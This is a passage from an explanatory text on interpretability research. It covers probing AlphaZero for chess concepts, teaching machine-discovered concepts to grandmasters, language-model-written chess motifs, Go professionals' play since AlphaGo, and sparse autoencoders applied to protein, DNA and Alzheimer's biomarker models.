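A model can still fail on cases similar to those it trained on. For five storms with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60, although it had trained on a similar storm with 126. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy in each part of the range, with enough cases. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 20 tests out of 20. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about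 300 successes in a row, and fewer Category 5 cyclones than that occur in a few years.

Users also need a warning when a case falls outside the range, and checking the inputs may not provide one. Many of the Category 5 storms that FourCastNet missed were still weak when the forecast began, so their inputs looked ordinary. A better warning would be a forecast intensity that levels off near that of the strongest storm in the training data. Users could then treat the forecast as a minimum. A range established from natural cases also offers little protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure, as in Go.

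For scientific discovery, reliability within a range is often not enough. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that discovery depends on mechanisms people can reuse for new questions, and that training for prediction alone does not reliably produce them. They cite the orbit network as the starkest example. Its failure looks less stark now that Liu and colleagues have trained ordinary transformers that represent the force almost perfectly. But they had to limit the networks' input, and they knew from Newton that two positions would be enough.

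## Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Liu and colleagues knew which law to look for in their networks because Newton had already found it. Nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for in a superhuman chess program. Chess is still a good place to search, because centuries of play have given people many concepts to compare with the program's, and a player who learns a new concept should find better moves.

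### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random weights, and learned entirely from games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and the positions just before it, and returns a probability for every possible move and an estimate between −1 and 1 of how the game will end. A search then explores sequences of moves, focusing on promising ones, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, as well as the results of the games. The improved network then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

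### Looking for concepts that people already have

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues investigated whether a network that had never seen a human game still represented human chess concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

McGrath and colleagues needed concepts that a program could calculate for any position. Some are simple, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, recorded as 1 or 0. Others are scores, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many of these scores from Stockfish 8, a chess engine programmed with human chess knowledge, and added 116 concepts of their own.

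For each concept they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If z₁, …, zₙ are the activations of one layer for a position, the probe's estimate of the concept is

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

Suppose a layer has two units, and three positions with activations (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 4) have mobility scores of 5, 3 and 1. The weights w = (2, 0) and the constant b = 1 give exactly these scores, so the probe can read mobility from the first unit alone. With real data no fit is perfect. The program looks for the weights that minimise

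average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

where c is the true value of the concept. The second term penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also squeezes its sum into the range from 0 to 1. AlphaZero's own weights don't change during any of this.

McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on positions it had not seen. Some concepts are easy to predict directly from the board position, so a high score alone would not show that AlphaZero had learned them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights. They repeated the procedure for all 20 layers in the main part of the network and at many points in a training run of one million steps.

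For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. A separate analysis predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a weighted sum of human concepts, which shows roughly when each concept began to matter to the evaluation.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to help predict the evaluation |
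| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to help too |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network settled on the common opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces were close to those in textbooks |

Kramnik gave a similar account without seeing these results. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps misvalued pieces in complicated positions and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety.

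The probes' accuracy typically rose over the network's first ten layers and then levelled off or fell. The later layers must do something else, such as choosing a move or calculating features that weren't on the list. One exception was the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which grew more accurate throughout the network.

A concept that a probe can read may play little part in the network's decisions. For example, Stockfish's imbalance score compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. Probes could read this score in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to the network's evaluation.

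In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen in an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's scoring formula ignores such captures because another part of the program follows exchanges to their end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has learned to look ahead slightly. If so, the probe's estimates were wrong because AlphaZero had represented something more useful than Stockfish's score.

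Some of what a network learns depends on chance during training. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave nearly 90% to the alternative. A concept found in a single network might likewise be a product of chance in that training run rather than a feature of chess.

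As with the striped photographs, probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also tried splitting activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

### Probing on shuffled starting positions

A probe trained on ordinary chess might detect familiar arrangements of pieces that tend to accompany a concept, and not the concept itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rules and strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings are useless.

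They studied a transformer that chooses moves without any search. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts, including knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on ordinary positions and tested them on both kinds of chess. The best kind used a concept vector with few nonzero entries.

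| Concept | Accuracy in ordinary chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

In Lomasov and colleagues' figures, the falls range from 1 to 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, although they describe the fall as 10–20% and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. Guessing would give 50%, so the best probe kept at least two thirds of its advantage over guessing for every concept.

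The problem may also be partly in the probes. Even if the network represents outposts equally well in both kinds of chess, a probe trained only on ordinary positions might have picked up a cue that is missing from Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had just 40 training examples of each concept.

In this network, too, human concepts were easiest to read in the early layers. The probes were 70–85% accurate in layers 2–5, but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien". A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move and can discard any information about the position that no longer affects it. Either way, a list of human concepts is least useful in the later layers.

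### Contrasting good lines with worse ones

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search those layers without human labels. The work first appeared in an October 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, 2023). In place of labels, the method uses AlphaZero's own evaluations. When AlphaZero searches, it examines many lines (sequences of moves and replies) and rates one as best. If that line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be easier to detect in the activations along that line than along the worse ones.

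The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Both versions came from late in training, so whatever separates them is something AlphaZero learned late. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one.

For each position, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line with worse lines from the same search. Some of these branched off at the first move and others a few moves later. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between the two might have been arbitrary.

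They then looked for the vector v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations after move t in the better line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. Minimising the sum of the absolute values makes most entries zero, for the same reason as in the probes. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and standard programs can solve it reliably.

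Suppose the layer has two units, and the activations in the better line minus those in the worse line are (2, 0) after one move and (1, 0) after another. If v must score the better line higher by at least 1 each time, then 2v₁ ≥ 1 and v₁ ≥ 1, so v₁ must be at least 1. The second unit doesn't affect either condition, so the smallest vector that meets both is v = (1, 0). If another worse line gives a difference of (−1, 2), then −v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1 must also hold, and the smallest vector becomes (1, 1). Schut and colleagues used several worse lines because each one rules out some vectors that fit the others by chance.

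This example adds a margin to the article's formula, which only requires the better line to score at least as high as the worse one. The vector (0, 0) always meets that requirement because it gives every line a score of zero. No vector is smaller, so the problem as printed always has zero as its answer. The researchers' program evidently found other vectors, because a zero vector would fit every position equally well and couldn't have picked out particular puzzles. A working version needs an extra requirement, such as a margin or a fixed length for v. Lomasov and colleagues adapted this method for their best probe, and the formula they printed has the same flaw.

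#### Where to look

Schut and colleagues chose their layers by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They fed both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1, and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2.

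| Layer | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games spanned about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, which helps choose the move, so Schut and colleagues searched these two layers. They take the extra directions as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. This evidence is indirect, because two programs playing each other may reach stranger positions than two people do, and strange positions can activate new combinations of units without involving a new concept. The ranks of the raw input are nearly equal, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but two sets of positions can have the same rank and still differ greatly in how the pieces work together.

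### Filtering out useless and familiar concepts

The search for vectors produces many candidates. Some represent ideas that people already know, and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only the vectors that passed two filters.

#### Can another network learn it?

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps a weaker player. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, other positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept. They chose the latest version whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

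They then trained the student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. If it had only memorised answers, it would not have improved on positions it had never seen. A student could also improve by imitating a stronger player on any positions, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison.

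Students that trained on prototypes improved faster on new prototypes than students that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first group reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, which makes the result harder to interpret. The prototypes may have been good chess lessons in general, perhaps because they came from positions that even a strong version of AlphaZero got wrong. Comparing them with the prototypes of a different concept would show more clearly whether students were learning the particular idea the vector represents.

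#### Is it missing from human games?

The novelty filter measures how well a concept vector can be rebuilt from the main directions in the activations for human games, and compares this with the directions for AlphaZero's games. If u₁, …, u_k are the k main directions from one set of games, the error is the length of whatever remains of v after subtracting the best combination of them. The novelty score is

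(error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions).

Suppose v = (3, 4), the only human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's only direction is (0, 1). The best human approximation of v is (3, 0), with an error of 4. The best approximation from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with an error of 3. The score is the difference, 4 − 3 = 1, and it is positive because AlphaZero's direction approximates the concept better than the human one. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both.

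"Novel" has a narrow meaning here because the filter uses grandmasters' games as the record of what people know, and those games contain only the ideas that players had a chance to use. The filter also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent the games, and that representation may not include everything a grandmaster sees in them. A familiar idea could pass the filter if it occurs mostly in positions that human players avoid. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new chess concept will usually be related to old ones, and that the new part may be the circumstances in which it applies.

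### The study with four grandmasters

Finally, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve four new puzzles per concept. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what a concept was about. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

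| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which matches a score of 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15.

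#### What the concepts look like on the board

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop took two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

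Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them for a long-term advantage in such a quiet position was unfamiliar. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan that followed "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

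The players' other comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and found some positions very complicated even for them.

Nobody has described the concept in words that would let another player apply it. Schut and colleagues roughly describe it as using short-term tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but concede that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also graphed how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. So they have recovered a direction in activation space and a set of examples. A grandmaster may be able to learn from the examples, as chess students learn from themed puzzles, even if nobody can say what the grandmaster learned.

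#### What four players can show

The article describes no control group. Players might have done better in the third phase because they had got used to the format, or because the new puzzles happened to be easier. They might also have learned a much more general lesson, that the right answer in this study tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues discuss this last possibility and reply that players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that players could still adjust a lot to the kind of move AlphaZero plays.

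The researchers trained some student networks on random positions, which was a good control. A similar control for people would give some players AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles. Since few players are this strong, each grandmaster could instead serve as their own control by also solving new puzzles for a concept they had not studied. Practice or a general liking for strange moves would then not easily explain a larger gain on the studied concepts.

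With only four players, chance is also hard to exclude. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for 8, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. But scores change by whole puzzles, and if each concept counts as one observation, any set of changes that fits these counts has a standard error of at least about 0.32, which puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

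Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives good reason to think that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in selected positions after seeing a few examples, but it doesn't establish that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

### Concepts written as short programs

Chess masters have also learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, without looking inside it. They noticed that it often advances a rook's pawn up the board to restrict the opposing king. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) automated this kind of discovery with language models. Its method, BinProp, produces concepts that people can read from the start.

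BinProp represents each concept as a motif, a short Python function that returns true or false for a position. A language model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it is true in 100,000 positions that are winning for the player to move and 100,000 that are losing. For instance, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate one already kept. The language model receives the results and tries again, for 100 rounds in all.

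BinProp explains why an engine prefers one move to another by picking the motifs that tend to become true after the better move but not after the worse one. Schut and colleagues used a similar contrast, but they compared activations instead of positions on the board.

#### A test for brittle explanations

Many differences between two positions are irrelevant. In one example, Black had a pawn on d6 after the better move but not after the worse one, although this had little to do with who was winning. Press and Golubev therefore tested each motif on three groups of eight positions that the language model had not seen:

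- Positives follow the better move and keep its advantage.
- Negatives follow the worse move.
- Nearby negatives begin like the positives, but the player then makes a later mistake and loses the advantage.

A good motif is true for the positives and false for both kinds of negative. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The motif about the pawn on d6 fails because the pawn is still there after the later mistake.

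Eight language models averaged 0.079 on 100 chess positions when they only proposed motifs for each position, and 0.235 with BinProp. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result, going from 0.031 to 0.296. BinProp improved all eight models' scores in Go, where Fable 5 again did best, going from 0.159 to 0.314.

The improvement is large, but the scores are low. Tossing a coin for every position would score about 0.35 on average, higher than any of these results. The comparison is a little unfair because positions from the same game resemble one another, so a real rule often gives the same answer for all of them and scores zero, which almost never happens with coin tosses. Still, a typical BinProp explanation is wrong more often than right on at least one of the three groups.

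Better explanations were often available. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best of the motifs BinProp selected for each position, the average would have risen from 0.235 to 0.356. Picking the best across all eight models would have raised it to 0.660. A large part of the problem is therefore choosing among the candidates, as it was with the protein models that produced a good structure but ranked a bad one higher.

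#### Are the motifs any use to players?

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp with the simpler ones and chose which better explained why one position was better than another. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. The players also often disagreed with one another. When two of them judged the same question, they chose the same explanation 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

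A test against the chess engine Stockfish gave clearer support. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to evaluate positions, and checked how often each set agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Sets with higher scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66, so the score seems to measure something that matters in chess.

Most of the 192 motifs that BinProp found in chess are familiar ideas or combinations of them. Being ahead in material and having both bishops each appear in most of the models' sets. A few motifs are less conventional, such as one from Claude Opus 5 that is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is much larger for the opponent. Players are familiar with having no safe moves, but they don't usually count how many they have.

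Schut and colleagues took their concepts from AlphaZero's activations but could hardly describe them. Anyone can read a BinProp motif, but it may have nothing to do with how the engine chose its move, and Press and Golubev don't claim that it does. Schut and colleagues also tested whether players found better moves after learning their concepts, while Press and Golubev did not test this for their motifs.

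### What Go players have learned from AI

Go professionals have trained with superhuman programs for about a decade, and their tournament games provide much more evidence than four grandmasters can. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, it played a move that its developers thought a human would have chosen about one time in 10,000. Professionals then began to study with such programs and question habits inherited from centuries of human play.

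*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. Cerioli and colleagues measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension.

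To calculate tension, they divide each position into groups of stones and contested areas. The Go program KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. They place an extra stone at random, many times over, and record which parts of the board change their expected owner together. Two parts get a strong link if they respond strongly together and lie close to each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It grows when many parts are linked at once, so a player in a high-tension position can't settle one fight without affecting several others. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, three groups all joined to one another by such links have a tension of 2w, and four have 3w.

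Tension in professional games was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Games between copies of Leela Zero, a strong Go program, have slightly more tension in the middle of the game than modern professional games.

More tension doesn't in itself mean better play. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners start fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind. Among human players, tension falls steadily as skill increases, so ordinary improvement can't explain the rise among professionals. Cerioli and colleagues separated the two kinds of tension with two further measures, the average distance between consecutive moves and the number of captured stones. By these measures, modern professionals are close to the engines and far from beginners. They have moved towards the engines over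 the decades, mainly because their games now include more captures.

Professional Go players now play slightly closer to the previous move than they did before 2016, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones. Neither change makes their play more like the engines', so they do not seem to have just copied where engines put their stones. If they learned something from AI, it was apparently a willingness to leave several fights unresolved at once.

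The paper's title overstates how certain it is that they learned it from AI. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part to a generation of programs that appeared around 2006, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The peak after 2016 fits better with learning from AI, but the study has no comparison group of professionals who avoided the new programs, so other changes in the professional game could have contributed. The measure also relies on KataGo's judgement. Adversarial opponents have shown that KataGo badly misjudges some positions, though Cerioli and colleagues did check its estimates against Leela Zero's.

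Earlier research they cite found other signs of learning. It linked exposure to AI in board games to better and more original moves, but also to players converging on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, at about the same time as the peak in tension.

Professionals have come to play more like engines, but they are still less accurate. In even positions, their error rate rises through the late middle of the game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' stays low.

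## Reading concepts out of biological models and language models

Biologists can extract thousands of a network's internal features and look each one up in large databases of what people already know about proteins and genes. Chess players have no comparable databases. The usual extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

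### Why a single unit can be hard to read

Researchers who examined networks one unit at a time, noting which inputs activate each, found many units with no single meaning. A well-known example in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

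Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts, in the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). Both units together are enough to identify the concept, but the first alone is not, because it would also be at −1 if the third concept were present instead. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if none were there. Superposition works only when few concepts are present at once.

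*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this explanation was wrong for the image network that convinced much of the field. Cammarata instead blames faults in that network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary later improvements to the design, 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it also holds for biological models, researchers could study the units directly, without a second network.

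### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a layer's activations x and calculates the strength of each feature:

f = max(0, W(x − μ) + b),

where μ is the average of the activations over many inputs, W and b are learned weights and constants, and the maximum replaces negative entries with zero. The list f is longer than x, often many times longer. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

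x̂ = μ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. In the example with three concepts, let the rows of W be the three directions and let μ and b be zero. For the activations (−1, 1.74), the encoder's sums are about −1, 2 and −1, so f is (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns the original activations.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

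The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. The first term alone would not pick out the right list. In the example, f = (1, 3, 1) also rebuilds the activations perfectly, because the three directions add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, however, the second term is 0.2 for (0, 2, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 3, 1). This term is the kind of built-in preference a learner needs to separate mixed factors, but it helps only if the network's concepts are sparse.

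The penalty also makes features slightly too weak. A strength of 1.95 gives a loss of 0.05² + 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct strength of 2. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by training on the reconstruction error alone. It keeps f sparse by setting all but the k largest entries to zero. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used this design for two models of cells, with k = 32.

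### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model. ESM-2 learns by guessing amino acids hidden during training, about 15% of the total, according to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026). The small version has six layers of 320 units, and Simon and Zou expanded each layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein entries that marks binding sites, domains and other properties.

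For each feature and concept, they calculated

precision = (amino acids where the feature is on and the concept applies) / (amino acids where the feature is on),

recall = (regions with the concept where the feature is on at least once) / (all regions with the concept),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is calculated over whole regions because a feature may respond to only part of one. For example, feature 7653 is on at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else in the test. Its precision and recall are both 1, so its F1 is also 1. If recall were calculated over amino acids instead, it would be 0.011 and F1 would be about 0.02.

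A feature matched a concept if F1 was above 0.5, both on the proteins used to find the match and on a separate set. This is a fairly lenient standard. A feature that is on somewhere in every relevant region passes with a precision of 0.34, meaning that about two thirds of the places where it is on are unrelated to the concept.

The best layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching units. Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence of superposition, but there were 32 times as many features as units, so the shares that matched were closer, at 25% and 14%. The comparison also put units at a disadvantage, because Simon and Zou counted a unit as on only when its value was high, so a unit that marks a concept with a strongly negative value would not match. The features covered 143 concepts and the units 15, which is better evidence that the autoencoder found something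 that can't be seen in single units, though having more features also gives more chances to cover a concept. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, the only matches left were features for single amino acids.

Later autoencoders are larger. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for ESMC, a protein model with six billion parameters. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for each amino acid. Anyone can download its results for 6.8 billion proteins.

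Researchers can also check a model's features against measurements instead of a database. Hosseini (2026), in *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models*, grouped the features of models that read images of tissue and compared the groups with measurements of gene activity in the same tissue. The score reflects how specifically a group of features follows each of 52 cell identities. Eight models trained on tissue scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three trained on ordinary photographs scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Models with no training on tissue therefore reached more than half the score of a typical tissue model.

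### Features that match nothing

Swiss-Prot's concepts covered fewer than 20% of the ESM-2 features. Some of the rest may be real patterns that Swiss-Prot lacks. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out that by 2025 curators had recorded only about 350 motifs in the main database of short functional patterns in proteins, because finding one by experiment takes a lot of work.

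To describe features without relying on the labels, Simon and Zou gave a language model, Claude, examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72. One feature it described responded to a spiral of flat strands, a shape that structural biologists already knew but Swiss-Prot did not label.

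Individual descriptions can be wrong even when predictions are good on average. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a structure-prediction model, warns that a description can sound coherent but be demonstrably false. For example, a language model might describe a feature as a motif at one end of the protein chain when the feature is also active at the other end. The paper's method therefore turns each description into a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

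A few apparent mistakes by features turned out to be correct detections of known patterns that Swiss-Prot had not labelled. Feature 939 responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a pattern that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein also contains the pattern. Another feature marks a domain found in certain protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro confirmed that a protein it picked out was missing the label for that domain. Simon and Zou also used a feature to propose binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes, which they say would need further work to validate.

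Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that drug developers want to keep stable when heated. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features in the models that rise with the melting temperature. Some correspond to known causes of stability, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, and others point to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory could test the new links by changing those amino acids and measuring the new melting temperature.

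### Genes and species in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from across the tree of life. Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained a sparse autoencoder on its 26th layer. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the model represents biological features that nobody had labelled in its training sequences. These include the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene kept in its final message and the parts cells cut out), sites where regulatory proteins attach, elements of protein structure, and prophages (viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA).

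*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested the approach more systematically on human DNA. The features that the autoencoder extracted from Evo 2 were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations of known concepts.

The CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) reports weaker results. It ran 1,500 pieces of DNA from three plants and two mammals through Evo 2 and used the features to sort them. It scored each task by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

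| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Any plant or any mammal | 1.000 |
| Human or mouse | 0.774 |
| Promoter or gene, in thale cress | 0.889 |
| Promoter or gene, in potato | 0.763 |
| Promoter or gene, in rice | 0.636 |
| Promoter or gene, in humans | 0.545 |
| Promoter or gene, in mice | 0.500 |
| Gene switched on or off by its regulator | 0.506 |

A promoter is the stretch of DNA just before a gene that contains its switches. CAIRN concludes that the features mainly reflect which branch of the tree of life a sequence comes from. The last row doesn't rule out a weak signal, because with 50 genes of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way. Still, someone who saw promoters and binding sites among the features could easily overestimate what the features reveal about gene control in mammals.

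### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

In the most interesting case so far, a feature in a network led to a measurement that doesn't need the network. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical tags on them called methyl groups. A classifier built on top of Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, and Goodfire wanted to know how.

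Previous research had linked Alzheimer's to patterns of methyl groups, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on these. Probes confirmed that Pleiades represented the patterns, but could not show whether the classifier used them. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire found no previous systematic study of fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's.

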